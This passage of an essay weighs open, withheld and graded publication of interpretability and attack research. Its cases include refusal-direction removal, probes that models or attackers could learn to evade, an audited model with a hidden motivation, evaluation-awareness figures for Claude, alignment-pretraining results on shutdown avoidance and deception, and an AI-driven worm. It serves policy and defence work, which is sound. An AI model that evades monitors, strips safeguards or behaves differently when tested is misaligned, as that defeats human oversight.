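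Some researchers already work roughly this way. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) names dual use as the main possible harm of its methods, since they could help people target a model's weaknesses. The researchers published the methods but demonstrated them on simple computation tasks and a small model, and they released no harmful prompts. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) describes the benefits of interpretability as "largely defensive" and treats tampering with the safety mechanisms of open-weight models as a possible, indirect concern. This understates the risk, because people have already shared thousands of "abliterated" models.

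### Scrutiny and replication

Explanations of how a model works are often wrong or incomplete, and outsiders can correct them only if they can read them. Barez and colleagues give an example from small networks trained on group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained the method the networks had learned. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both explanations were incomplete and offered a broader one that covered both.

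Errors like these are more serious when the question is whether a model is safe. Suppose a team examines 30% of a model's computation and reports that it found no mechanism for deception. Such a mechanism could still exist in the other 70%. Readers need the full paper, not just its conclusion, to see that gap.

A critic could accept all this and still argue that a few trusted teams could check the work in private. The usual reply is that nobody knows in advance who will find the mistake. The history of research on group operations supports that reply, but only for harmless work. It does not show that an analysis of a model's safeguards needs thousands of readers rather than ten good ones.

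### More people working on defence

Companies that release interpretability tools mostly say they want more people to be able to study what happens inside models. Anthropic gave this reason in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), adding that understanding of AI "lags far behind" progress in its capabilities. Its tools produce attribution graphs, which are partial maps of the steps a model took towards an answer. Users can also change a feature and see how the answer changes.

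In *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B* (January 2025), the interpretability company Goodfire said it was releasing its sparse autoencoders to speed up progress in interpretability. It listed stronger protection against jailbreaks among their early uses. In *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* (2024), Google claimed more broadly that open access and collaboration are "essential for developing safe and beneficial AI".

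Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) accompanied what the company believed was the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory. The tools cover every size of the Gemma 3 model, up to 27 billion parameters. Producing them required storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters in total, which few universities could afford. The company hoped outside researchers would use the tools to develop defences against jailbreaks, among other things. Such releases also build on one another. Anthropic, a competitor, based its public graphs for a Gemma model on tools from Google's earlier release.

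Attackers receive the same tools. Gemma Scope 2 includes some made for studying jailbreaks and refusal in chat models, and an attacker could use them to look for weak points. Well-funded attackers could build such tools themselves, so keeping them private would mainly hold back people with less money, including most academics and most petty criminals. The refusal attack, which has the clearest record of real use, needs no feature dictionary, so the dictionaries add little to it. They might add more to attacks that nobody has developed yet.

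The tools also help people make models more capable, which was the worry in 2022 and 2023. In April 2026, Alibaba Cloud introduced sparse autoencoders for its Qwen models and said that interpretability could become one of the "core engines driving model evolution". *Qwen-Scope* (2026), the Qwen team's technical report, describes several such uses. Training that discouraged certain language features cut unwanted switches into another language by more than half in most tests. The team also used steering to make a model repeat itself endlessly, then trained it not to. The largest of three models scored 82.4% on a multilingual mathematics test after this training, compared with 77.6% after ordinary training of the same kind. Its scores on some other tests fell slightly, and the team called the overall effect mixed.

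The same tools improved safety. The Qwen team used features to find gaps in its safety training data and wrote examples to fill them. Trained on 8,000 examples, the model scored 77.75% on safety when half of them came from this method and 71.75% when all came from the ordinary data. So the tools gave the team modest gains in both safety and capability. Hobbhahn was right that capability gains take further work, but that is no longer a safeguard once a company has done the work and published the method.

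One result from the Qwen team is less encouraging for defenders. The researchers first tried to steer models towards better answers, but this worked poorly on problems that needed several exact steps of reasoning. They turned to bad examples because "undesirable behaviors are easier to induce than correct ones". They were referring to repetition rather than dangerous advice, but the same asymmetry could favour an attacker who only wants to make a model misbehave.

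### Accountability

Companies increasingly use interpretability to support their safety claims, and publication lets outsiders check the method. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool that turns activations into ordinary sentences. One copy of a model writes a description of an activation, and another copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

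Anthropic tested the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motivation, which produced dozens of odd habits such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Auditors with the tool found the motivation only 12 to 15% of the time without seeing the training data that had caused it, but auditors with other interpretability tools succeeded less than 3% of the time.

Anthropic then used the tool to check its own models before release. In one safety evaluation, the descriptions suggested that Claude suspected a test in 16% of cases, although it never said so. The figure was 26% for problems in a popular coding test and below 1% for real conversations. If those figures are right, safety tests may make a model's behaviour look better than it is elsewhere.

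The company warns that the descriptions can be wrong and sometimes include invented details. It released the training code and finished versions of the tool for several open models, so other researchers can measure how often that happens. They cannot run the tool on Claude because they don't have its weights. A full check of a company's claims therefore requires access to its model, but publishing the method allows a partial check that would be impossible if the method were also secret.

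Expecting to publish may also make researchers more careful, because knowing that strangers will examine their evidence gives them a reason to make it clear and robust. Private reviewers can create some of the same pressure.

### Safeguards that depend on secrecy

If a safeguard fails once people know how it works, withholding a paper protects the safeguard only until someone else makes the same discovery. Cryptographers have long tried to design ciphers that stay secure even when an attacker knows everything except the key. Barez and colleagues recommend something similar for AI. Before release, developers can test a system against attackers who know all its safeguards, and should combine safeguards that work in different ways.

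The comparison with cryptography is imperfect because AI developers do not yet have a safeguard as dependable as a good cipher. Publishing the features that a monitor watches could break a flawed monitor that was still catching misuse. The developer of a hosted model can publish the general method but treat the list of features like a key, keeping it private and changing it from time to time. That doesn't work for an open-weight model, since an attacker with the weights can search for the features directly.

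A future AI system might itself be the adversary. A commenter on Hobbhahn's essay argued that researchers should assume a dangerous AI has already learned about any tool posted online, and may have learned from the internet how the tool works and how to manipulate it. Barez and colleagues similarly say that capable models might learn to hide information from published methods, which could start an arms race "with no clear endpoint".

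Advocates of openness can answer that researchers need to know whether their tools still work on a model that is trying to evade them, and that more people can test this if the tools are public. Developers can also try to keep such papers out of a model's training data, though some would probably get through. This answer seems reasonable for general methods, but it is weaker for the exact tests a company uses to decide whether a model is safe to release, because a model that has learned the test may pass it without being safe.

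### What the companies say about misuse

Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not discuss misuse in their 2025 and 2026 announcements. Goodfire had discussed it earlier, when it offered its tools through a hosted service before releasing them openly. In *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, McGrath, Balsam and colleagues (2024) wrote that releasing sparse autoencoders for the leading open models of the time would not meaningfully affect risks such as biological weapons or persuasion, because those models did not seem capable enough. This December 2024 judgement becomes less reassuring as open models improve, and Goodfire promised to keep tracking the risks.

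McGrath and colleagues also removed about 30% of the features from the tool for the smaller Llama model and 3.5% from the one for the larger. These figures include features that never became active, so the share removed as harmful was lower. Goodfire left toxic features out of the open release for the larger model too, and invited safety researchers to ask for them. Removing the features made misuse less convenient but did not prevent it, because the model and the conversations used to train the tool were available to others, and a determined person could train a replacement.

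The Qwen team was more open about the problem but did less to address it. *Qwen-Scope* admits that interpretability research "does not yet provide sufficient safeguards against misuse". The team still released 14 sets of sparse autoencoders for seven models and relied on its terms of use, which forbid interfering with a model's capabilities for non-scientific purposes. Anyone who breaks the terms loses permission to use the tools but still has the copy they downloaded.

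## The case for withholding findings

Some researchers think dangerous findings should be protected before release, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy. Hardly any of them want to keep all interpretability research secret. The most serious advocates of withholding in 2023 wanted to keep the most powerful findings secret, and to have the arrangements for doing so ready before those findings were made.

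### A closed community

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, supported interpretability research but did not think all of it should stay open indefinitely. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023), he asked researchers to keep their work closed if it could significantly advance AI capabilities. He wanted a cross-organisation network whose members would share freely with one another and promise not to use what they learned to build more capable models. He said elsewhere that year that, if the choice were his alone, he would create a large interpretability community whose work was open only to its members.

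He didn't think interpretability research needed to go private yet, because it did not seem close to dangerous insights and closing it early would slow its growth. But he expected that if the field became good enough to make AI safe, researchers would stumble on serious capability improvements first, so it would have to go private before then. He also thought open research aimed directly at capabilities was a much bigger problem.

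Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, thought the field had done little for capabilities only because it was still so bad at understanding models. He thought that to make AI safe, researchers would probably need to understand language models well enough to write one by hand, without training, that was about as good as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. People had found the current designs largely by guesswork, so anyone with that much understanding could probably improve on them enormously.

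Bushnaq worried that researchers at different organisations had no secure way to discuss such a discovery. He suggested vetting people and having them sign confidentiality agreements, or at least give their word to keep quiet. If the field waited for a breakthrough before setting this up, it would lose time when it could least spare it. A commenter on Soares's essay proposed a central list of trusted people and a forum off the public internet. The commenter accepted that this would slow research, but had no alternative that would slow it less.

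Stephen Casper, another AI safety researcher, thought that if work is too risky to publish, it may often be better not to do it, since other people can misuse or copy it. He thought anyone who does it anyway should have no financial stake in the results. Nanda made nearly the same point about choosing projects, but used it to defend openness. Casper also doubted that interpretability should have its own publication rule. Many techniques that make a network easier to understand also make it worse at its task, and he thought those were especially worth publishing. One exception he gave was model editing, which attackers can use to plant false facts.

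### From faster progress to attacks

All three worried mainly that interpretability would speed up AI progress, and none was writing about people who strip safeguards from models. There was already some evidence for this worry, as two papers on improving models had taken a core idea from Anthropic's study of induction heads, small mechanisms that help a model continue a pattern it has already seen.

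Attacks require far less than a deep understanding of models. Arditi and colleagues could remove refusals by erasing a direction in models' activations without being sure what that direction represented. If the field had waited to withhold findings until it understood models deeply, it would have been too late to withhold this one.

Deciding whom to trust with a finding is easier when the worry is attacks than when it is more capable models. The leading AI companies do much of the best interpretability research, but they are also best placed to turn an insight into a more capable model, so Soares's network would have had to exclude them or rely on their promises. A company that learns of an attack on its own model, by contrast, usually has good reason to fix the weakness. Keeping the finding from everyone else is harder, because many more people can afford to remove the refusals from an open-weight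 model than the few organisations that can train a leading one.

### What a team can't take back

A team can't withdraw a finding once it has published it, because even if every copy disappeared, someone who remembered the method could rebuild it. A team that is unsure about a finding and expects to learn more soon therefore has a good reason to wait, since it can still publish later.

The argument for withholding findings still holds when the concern is attacks, and it is strongest for open-weight models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which sets out how to test models against jailbreaks, notes that the dual-use risk is especially significant when an attack works on open-weight models, because they cannot be fixed centrally. Publishing an attack on a hosted model does little further harm once the developer has fixed the flaw.

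Withholding makes the most sense for a detailed attack on an open-weight model already in wide use, if defenders can learn what they need from a general warning. The details would help attackers for years and give defenders little more to act on. The case is weaker if the details add little to known attacks, or if someone else would soon discover them.

### Why a harmless record proves little

Most findings have little effect, but a few have a large one, so publishing five minor results without causing harm is poor evidence that publishing a major one will be safe.

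A good record can easily mislead. Suppose that one finding in 100 leads to serious harm. The chance that 20 findings in a row cause none is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so a field with that record has learned almost nothing about its risk. The chance falls to 5% only after about 300 findings. Even 300 harmless findings would be weak evidence about the next important one if they were all minor, because the calculation assumes that every finding carries the same risk.

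Attacks come mostly from a few findings. The refusal direction has led to thousands of altered models, while many other interpretability findings have no reported misuse. But the benefits also come mostly from a few findings, so if the field withheld every result with a small chance of causing disaster, it could also withhold the one defenders need most.

If a few findings cause most of the harm, researchers can limit it by withholding only those findings, provided they can recognise them. This was possible with the finding on refusal, because Arditi and colleagues had measured before publishing how often the altered models complied with harmful requests. It is much harder to recognise the danger of a general insight that becomes harmful only when somebody combines it with another.

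### Training against a published test

Suppose researchers publish a probe that detects deception, and a company trains its model until the probe stops detecting any. The model may have stopped deceiving people, or it may now represent deception in a way the probe misses. The probe can't distinguish these two cases. A different test that wasn't used in training has a better chance of doing so, so it makes sense to keep some tests in reserve.

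Reserve tests must also be kept from the company that built the model. It has the strongest reason to train against them, and it may do so unintentionally by keeping whichever version of the model scores best. An outside evaluator would have to hold the tests and reveal only the results.

Attackers can use a published test in a similar way, by changing their inputs until the test no longer flags them. *BioRefusalAudit* (2026) describes a tool that measures which kinds of prompt activate or bypass a model's refusal mechanism, and acknowledges that an adversary could use its scores to search for better wording. The researchers published their findings anyway, because anyone could observe the same behaviour through ordinary testing. They required a signed declaration for access to some material and relied on a licence that forbids harmful use. They recommend that anyone who later finds a direction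 that can disable refusal tell the model's developer before publishing. Arditi and colleagues had described such a direction two years earlier.

### Models that read the research

Future models may also learn from papers about how researchers inspect them. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that what people write about AI affects how models behave. They trained versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model on data that differed only in its content about AI. They then tested each version on thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving its developers.

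With ordinary training data, the model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Filtering out most discussion of AI reduced this to 31%. Keeping that discussion and adding invented documents about well-behaved AI reduced it to 9%. The invented documents covered the same kinds of scenario as the test questions, but the pattern was similar on questions with no matching documents, where the rates were 40%, 22% and 6%. The model trained with the added documents still did better after all the models had further training to make them safe and helpful.

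Models pick up tendencies from what people write about AI, but adding good examples worked much better than removing text. Tice and colleagues did not test whether reading about a probe makes a model better at evading it, which is the more worrying possibility for interpretability. Even if a developer keeps papers about probes out of the training data, a model that can search the web may find them later.

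An attacker can also have a model read a paper for them. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that automation makes the dual-use problem "fundamentally asymmetric". It suggests that unconditional openness may no longer be viable, particularly for biological risks, though it favours structured access over complete secrecy. In interpretability, publishing an idea but withholding the code gives less protection if an AI agent can write the code from the idea. But an agent may not need the paper, since Claude Code found the weakness in idle neurons by itself.

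### Who decides, and who can check

In December 2026, companies and the US government were withholding findings in cryptography, a different field from interpretability. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had paused their cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US code-breaking agency, and that the NSA was considering whether to require security clearances and a first look at significant findings. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*,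 reported that the talks had stayed secret for months and that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing research, because discoveries may not stay within one country or a few laboratories. Delay is useful here because it gives people time to move to newer encryption standards that these weaknesses do not affect. It would achieve less for an open-weight model, because nobody can replace the old copies.

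Soares left the decision about interpretability findings to researchers, but researchers often do little about risks they recognise. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Dual use came up in 31 of them (57%), but only 15% of the 54 reported a specific countermeasure. Of the 31, 48% offered no countermeasure, not even general advice on defence. Of all 54 papers, 43% came without code and did not give security as the reason, so readers could not tell whether the researchers had withheld it as a precaution.

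The same uncertainty would arise if an AI company withheld a finding about its own model. Evidence that the model's safeguards are weak could help attackers, but it could also embarrass the company. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) proposes that a review committee and a named outside reviewer decide such cases and record them in a public log. He recognises that an exception for dangerous information could otherwise become an excuse for hiding findings selectively. Outsiders would learn from the log that a finding exists and who agreed to withhold it, but they still couldn't check whether it was right.

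Outsiders may do little checking even when papers are public. In a pilot study of ten AI safety papers, two of them on interpretability, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim. This only slightly weakens the argument that publication brings scrutiny. The sample was tiny, Navaie scored it alone, and a new paper can rarely cite a replication of itself because other teams usually do that work later.

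### What secrecy costs people outside the large laboratories

Researchers at a large company can keep a finding confidential and still discuss it with colleagues. Independent researchers and small groups have few colleagues to ask and rely on publication to get noticed by employers and funders. In the 2023 discussion, one supporter of closure admitted that their best plan was to keep findings within a single research group, and that they had no good answer for researchers who don't belong to a group. The supporter wondered about a website where authors could choose their readers.

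A commenter on Soares's essay thought that people who imagine interpretability as a search for one big insight underestimate the harm of secrecy. Much of the work is building tools, which improve when thousands of people use them, complain and make small changes, as happened with the software for training neural networks. The commenter would accept AI capabilities being six months further ahead in five years if everyone could by then look inside their own models fairly easily.

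Secrecy about attacks would also hurt people with few resources. A small business that builds a service on an open-weight model needs to know how easily someone can remove the model's refusals. Otherwise, it may rely on those refusals as its only safeguard. To learn this, it needs somebody to publish the basic finding with enough evidence to make it believable, but working attack code isn't necessary.

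Secrecy would also work badly if only cautious researchers practised it. Another commenter on Soares's essay pointed out that if the researchers most worried about AI hold back, those who are less worried will set the pace. Similarly, if careful teams kept their findings private, more of the public research could come from people who had given little thought to misuse.

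## The case for graded release

People on both sides of this argument make exceptions. Barez and colleagues would withhold some findings, and Soares thought interpretability research could stay public for the time being. Supporters of graded release start from those exceptions and want a way to sort findings by risk, along with practical ways to release part of a finding while withholding the rest.

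### Differential publishing

The researchers who collected the views of Nanda, Bushnaq and Casper in 2023 also proposed their own approach, which they called differential publishing. A team would publish low-risk findings widely. If a finding might help people build more capable models, the team would first show it to a few trusted people and organisations.

They described four steps, each with a larger readership. The first is a private document, which a team sends to people it trusts to keep it confidential, who are rarely newcomers. The second is a post on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, where an unusually large share of readers care about AI safety. The third is a preprint, which reaches academics, who seldom count blog posts as research. The fourth is a paper at a major conference, which reaches the widest and most mixed audience. Work released at one step can also reach the readers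 of another. For example, Nanda's work on grokking spread among academics after a Twitter thread about it went viral.

They thought basic insights into how networks work carried the most risk, because such insights could lead to new designs or training methods. Probes and other detection tools seemed safer to them, and another example of a known mechanism safer still.

That ranking makes sense if the worry is faster AI progress, but it is a poor guide to the risk of attacks. An attacker can do little straight away with a general theory of how models store concepts, but can immediately use one more refusal direction found in a model that thousands of people have just downloaded.

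The size of the readership also matters less for attacks. An attack on an open-weight model can do harm as soon as people who want it can find it, and they can find a forum post through a search engine as easily as a conference paper. The important step is therefore the move from private circulation to any public release.

More recently, Navaie proposed four levels of release, meant to separate the evidence for a result from the means of using it. Short of full publication, a team can redact the sensitive parts and record why. It can share weights, prompts or test records with vetted outsiders who check the work. It can also announce a result now and release the materials later, once the risk has fallen or a defence exists.

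### How teams release part of a finding

Coordinated disclosure comes from software security. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, describe the usual process, in which the vendor and the person who found the flaw often agree on a timetable, and one or both later publish the flaw with advice on how users can protect themselves. Lent and colleagues recommend that people who find flaws in language models contact those affected 60 to 90 days before publishing, and say in the paper that they did so.

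Graded release can work well for a hosted model. In 2024, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found a way to steal part of one of OpenAI's models. They told the company and published after it had reduced the risk.

A software flaw may need only a few new lines of code, but a flaw in a model may need expensive retraining, and an open-weight model may have nobody maintaining it. Lent and colleagues suggest trying to disclose the flaw anyway, by writing to the developer or posting a notice on the site that hosts the model. They also point out that disclosure doesn't scale, because researchers earn credit for testing many models but must contact each developer individually. Arditi and colleagues, for example, would have had to contact four companies about the refusal direction.

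A team can also publish its paper but share the most sensitive materials only on request. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), a study of weaknesses in language-model systems, makes its protocol, scoring rules and cleaned-up prompts public but limits the full transcripts to peer reviewers and the affected companies. The researchers can also give reviewers a cryptographic commitment, a short code calculated from the restricted files. An auditor can later use it to confirm that everyone received the same data, because the code would no longer match if the files were altered.

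The worm described in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) would have been much more dangerous to release. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine, and this one used an open-weight language model to work out a new attack for each machine it targeted. In 15 week-long trials on a sealed network of 33 machines, it copied itself to 62% of them on average.

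The team told several Canadian government bodies about the threat before releasing the paper. The paper gives the results but leaves out parts of the worm's design, and the team keeps the code under access controls. It plans to release the test network openly so that others can try out defences. During the research, it also chose not to make the worm harder to detect, because it could prove the threat without doing so. That choice also removed the risk of such an improvement leaking.

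If materials are "available on request", somebody has to judge the requests. Guan and colleagues were still working out a vetting process with their university when their paper appeared.

Structured access goes further, for example by letting an outside researcher send instructions to a developer's servers to read or change a model's activations, and returning only the results. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) describes a scheme by Charnock and colleagues that grades outside evaluators' access by how much of the model they can use, what they learn about it and how long they have. Charnock and colleagues argue, however, that tighter limits make evaluators more likely to miss a real fault. An auditor given two weeks, for instance, may run out of time before finding one.

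Conferences can make researchers think about all this before they submit a paper. Guan and colleagues followed the standards of the computer-security field, citing the ethics section of the 2026 call for papers from USENIX Security, a leading conference. Their ethics statement comes before the introduction and covers who could be affected, the work's possible benefits and harms, how the team reduced the harms, and why the research was worth doing.

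A checklist with the wrong questions is much less useful. Lent and colleagues looked at one written for language research in general. Its questions are whether anyone could use the work for military purposes, to harm or oppress people, or to manipulate them. For research on attacks the answer is nearly always yes, so the checklist does not separate minor findings from dangerous ones.

### How often researchers do it

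Lent and colleagues also examined 80 peer-reviewed papers on language model attacks and defences, published between 2019 and 2024. None reported coordinated disclosure, and 41 did not discuss ethics. About 37% mentioned that the work might be misused. 36% came without usable code, which makes it harder for defenders to test their systems.

The survey gives no total for papers that reduced harm in other ways, but it highlights two. One team tested a data-stealing attack on invented private records that it had planted in the training data, so no real person's data was at risk. Another did not attack systems that people were using.

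The finding that no paper mentioned disclosure probably overstates the neglect. Many teams attacked old models or small ones they had trained themselves, so there was often nobody to warn. Some teams may have warned a company without saying so in the paper. But even the papers on attacks against newer commercial models didn't mention disclosure. All the papers counted were security papers from language-research venues, so they are only a rough guide to what interpretability researchers do.

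Awareness of the danger doesn't reliably lead to caution. *Recognition Without Mitigation* reviewed 54 papers on AI hacking agents, half of which released code or prompts. Of those 27, 70% acknowledged dual use, compared with 44% of the papers that released neither. If teams had mostly withheld code for safety reasons, one would expect the opposite pattern.

### Tests for deciding what to release

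The most developed tests come from MLCommons, a group through which companies and universities build shared AI benchmarks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* lists several properties of a weakness that should affect its release. In rough terms, they are:

- severity, or how much harm the weakness could lead to;
- transferability, or whether an attack on one system works on others;
- scalability, or how easily attackers can repeat it;
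- patchability, or whether anyone can fix it for all users.

It also distinguishes releases that only document a weakness from those that materially reduce the effort, skill or resources needed to exploit it. Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar distinction in their cryptography announcement, which told other organisations what to do without showing how to exploit the weaknesses.

MLCommons had to apply the tests to its own results. When it tried known jailbreaks on eight open-weight models, the share of unsafe answers rose from about 11% to 19%. It published an overall grade for each model and combined results for each type of harm, but withheld the prompts, the code and the names of the attacks. Since the attacks were already known, withholding these details mainly keeps people from learning which ones work best and developers from training their models to pass the benchmark.

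For each type of harm, MLCommons considered the worst realistic outcome rather than the typical one, and it assumed that it could never withdraw a result once published. Its plans therefore differ by subject. It expects never to publish individual models' results on weapons of mass harm. It hopes to publish those on child sexual exploitation once it can give proper margins of error, because child-safety experts advised that they would help the organisations that respond to it. Grading can thus lead to more openness as well as less.

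### Two invented cases

The tests MLCommons wrote for benchmarks can also apply to interpretability. Suppose a university team trains a feature dictionary for a popular open-weight model. The team finds 12 features that together control whether the model recognises a dangerous request, and measures what happens when it switches each one off.

Suppose a second team finds a flaw in a company's hosted chatbot. The company uses a probe to detect dangerous conversations, but a certain style of wording stops the probe from flagging them 60% of the time. The chatbot is considerably more capable than the open-weight model.

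| Test | Feature dictionary for an open-weight model | Flaw in a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Moderate, limited by what the model can do | Higher, because the model is more capable |
| Transferability | Works on this model and perhaps on versions that others have adapted from it | Works on one company's service, as far as the team knows |
| Scalability | One person can alter the model and share it with thousands | Anyone with an account can paste in the wording until the company blocks it |
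| Patchability | Nobody can fix the copies already downloaded | The company can retrain the probe and protect every user at once |
| Effect of release | The labelled list of 12 features saves an attacker a long search | The wording takes no skill to use before the fix and is of little use afterwards |

The chatbot flaw looks worse than the dictionary when it is discovered, because it affects a stronger model and takes no expertise to exploit. Yet the team that found the flaw should be able to publish almost everything within a few months, while the team with the dictionary may have to keep part of its work private for years.

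Most of the difference comes from whether the flaw can be patched, because that determines what a delay can achieve. Suppose people use the open-weight model for three years and misuse the finding at a steady rate. Holding it back for 90 days prevents about 8% of the misuse (90 of 1,095 days). If the company needs 60 days to fix its chatbot, the same delay prevents all of the misuse, provided nobody else discovers the flaw before the fix.

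The second team should therefore tell the company, supply the exact wording and agree on a date. After the company has fixed the problem, the team should check that small variations on the wording no longer work, then publish the full explanation so that other developers that use probes can learn from it.

The team has to decide which parts of the dictionary it is willing to let strangers keep permanently. It could publish the paper, including the size of the effect and the fact that a few features control this behaviour. It could also release the dictionary without the 12 features and share those with vetted researchers. Withholding them would only slow misuse, as with Goodfire's filtered tools, so it would be worth doing only if attackers had no easier way to get the same result.

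Small changes to the facts would change these answers. If the wording also worked on open-weight models that use a similar probe, publishing it after the company's fix would still expose those models, and the team would have to treat the wording more like the 12 features. If the dictionary revealed nothing about safety behaviour, the team could release all of it at once.

### Giving defenders a head start

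A developer can also grade a release by giving defenders access before everyone else. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to study this for AI models that help both attackers and defenders. If both sides get the model at the same time, defenders may have to work harder just to stay as secure as they were. Releasing it to defenders first gives them time to protect themselves, though the developer has to weigh that benefit against the downsides of waiting.

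Anthropic tried graded release in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* page lists launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

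By late May, the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they or the model rated as high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's progress report *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version.

Repairs to open-source software went much more slowly. Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75. The company follows the usual rule in software security, which allows 90 days before publication, or about 45 days after a fix if that comes sooner. Much of the 90 days remained, and Anthropic thought it had missed some fixes, but some maintainers had also asked it to report flaws more slowly because they couldn't keep up. A head start would likewise be of little use to a small developer that received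 a long list of weaknesses in its model and didn't have time to fix them.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Anthropic could at least try to shut them out because the model ran on servers that it or its partners controlled, whereas a team whose confidential paper leaks can't cut off access to the copies.

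Outsiders could not check much of what Anthropic reported. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Bruce Schneier complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that the company was asking people to trust it instead of giving details. Anthropic answered that publishing the details would endanger users until the fixes were widely installed. That is a sound reason for delay, but it meant the public had to judge the programme largely by the company's own figures.

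In June, Anthropic released the next version to the public with safeguards, as Claude Fable 5. It also gave a small group of defenders Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed. The restriction now applied to what each group could do with the model. A developer can do this with a model it hosts, but a research team cannot attach safeguards to a finding it publishes.

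### Thresholds, self-assessment and insiders

The MLCommons tests cover what a team should consider but not how to weigh the answers, and they set no numerical threshold for "materially". Two teams could therefore agree on every fact about the feature dictionary and still disagree about releasing it.

A team could choose its threshold for restricting findings before it has any results. It might decide, for example, to restrict any finding that raises an attack's success rate by more than 20 percentage points over the best public method. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, but setting it early would make it harder to adjust once the team had an exciting paper to publish. An institution could go further and set research levels modelled on the biosafety levels used in biology laboratories.

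Researchers usually make these judgements about their own work, and they reach different conclusions. Lent and colleagues found that some teams called their defences impossible to misuse, while another warned that attackers might study its defence to get around it. These teams also wanted to publish, which gave them a reason to see the risk as small.

In *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah present a better way to steer diffusion language models, which write by refining a whole passage at once instead of adding one word after another. They are franker than most about the risk, and admit in their impact statement that someone with access to a model's internals could use such steering to produce biased or deceptive text that still reads well. They released no tools aimed at harmful traits, and demonstrated the method on topic, style and positive or negative tone.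 That was a sensible precaution, but they judged for themselves that it was enough, and nothing obvious limits the published method to harmless traits.

Outside review helps if the reviewers are independent. MLCommons sent its early results and its release plans to outside experts, and it keeps the full evidence for authorised auditors. However, the review it mentions of its attack code came from one of its own member organisations.

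Graded release also favours people who already have connections. Weeks after Mythos Preview launched, The Next Web reported that no European government had access and that the White House was blocking Anthropic's plan to add about 70 organisations. Reuters found that very few banks in Britain had access, and most of those were branches of American banks. Banks without access had less help finding the same kinds of flaws their competitors had.

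The trusted circles proposed in 2023 would have a similar effect on interpretability, since they would usually leave out newcomers. Publishing the rules for access, allowing appeals against refusals, and offering a hosted tool where possible would all help. The operator of a hosted tool can risk giving access to people it barely knows.

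## How much attackers gain over cheaper methods

The three views on publication differ first on how much a finding helps attackers who already have other methods. People who think those methods work nearly as well will see little danger in publishing, while those who think the finding gives attackers a new ability, or gives many more people an existing one, will want to withhold some of it.

### Calculating uplift

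A rise in an attacker's chances of success does not show how much harm a finding will do. That also depends on how many people use it and what each success allows them to do:

extra harm = number of attackers × rise in success rate over the best existing method × harm per success

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 attackers use each of two findings. The first raises an attack's success rate on an open-weight model from 90% to 92%, which gives 20 more successes. The second raises an attack's success rate on a hosted model from 1% to 6%, which gives 50 more. If each success is equally harmful, the second finding does more damage, even though a 92% success rate sounds far more alarming than a 6% one.

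In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) instead recommend dividing people's performance with an AI model by their performance without it. The hosted finding would score 6 and the open-weight one about 1.02. This ratio exposes new abilities well. If nobody could do the task before, it is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a reason for the closest scrutiny. But it is a poor guide to total harm. When the old method already works 90% of the time, the ratio cannot exceed 1.11, however many people use the new one.

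The formula also assumes that the same people attack either way, but an easier method can attract new attackers. If the open-weight finding is so easy to use that 500 more people try it, the 1,500 attackers succeed 1,380 times, compared with 900 before. Of the 480 extra successes, 460 come from the new attackers and only 20 from the better success rate.

### What the refusal researchers said about the risk

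In their April 2024 post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, Arditi and colleagues wrote that they did not believe their finding introduced "any new risks". They pointed out that other researchers had already shown that anyone could cheaply remove a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, or training it further, on a small set of examples. They also noted that the developers of the models studied in the post had released the base versions, which had never had safety training.

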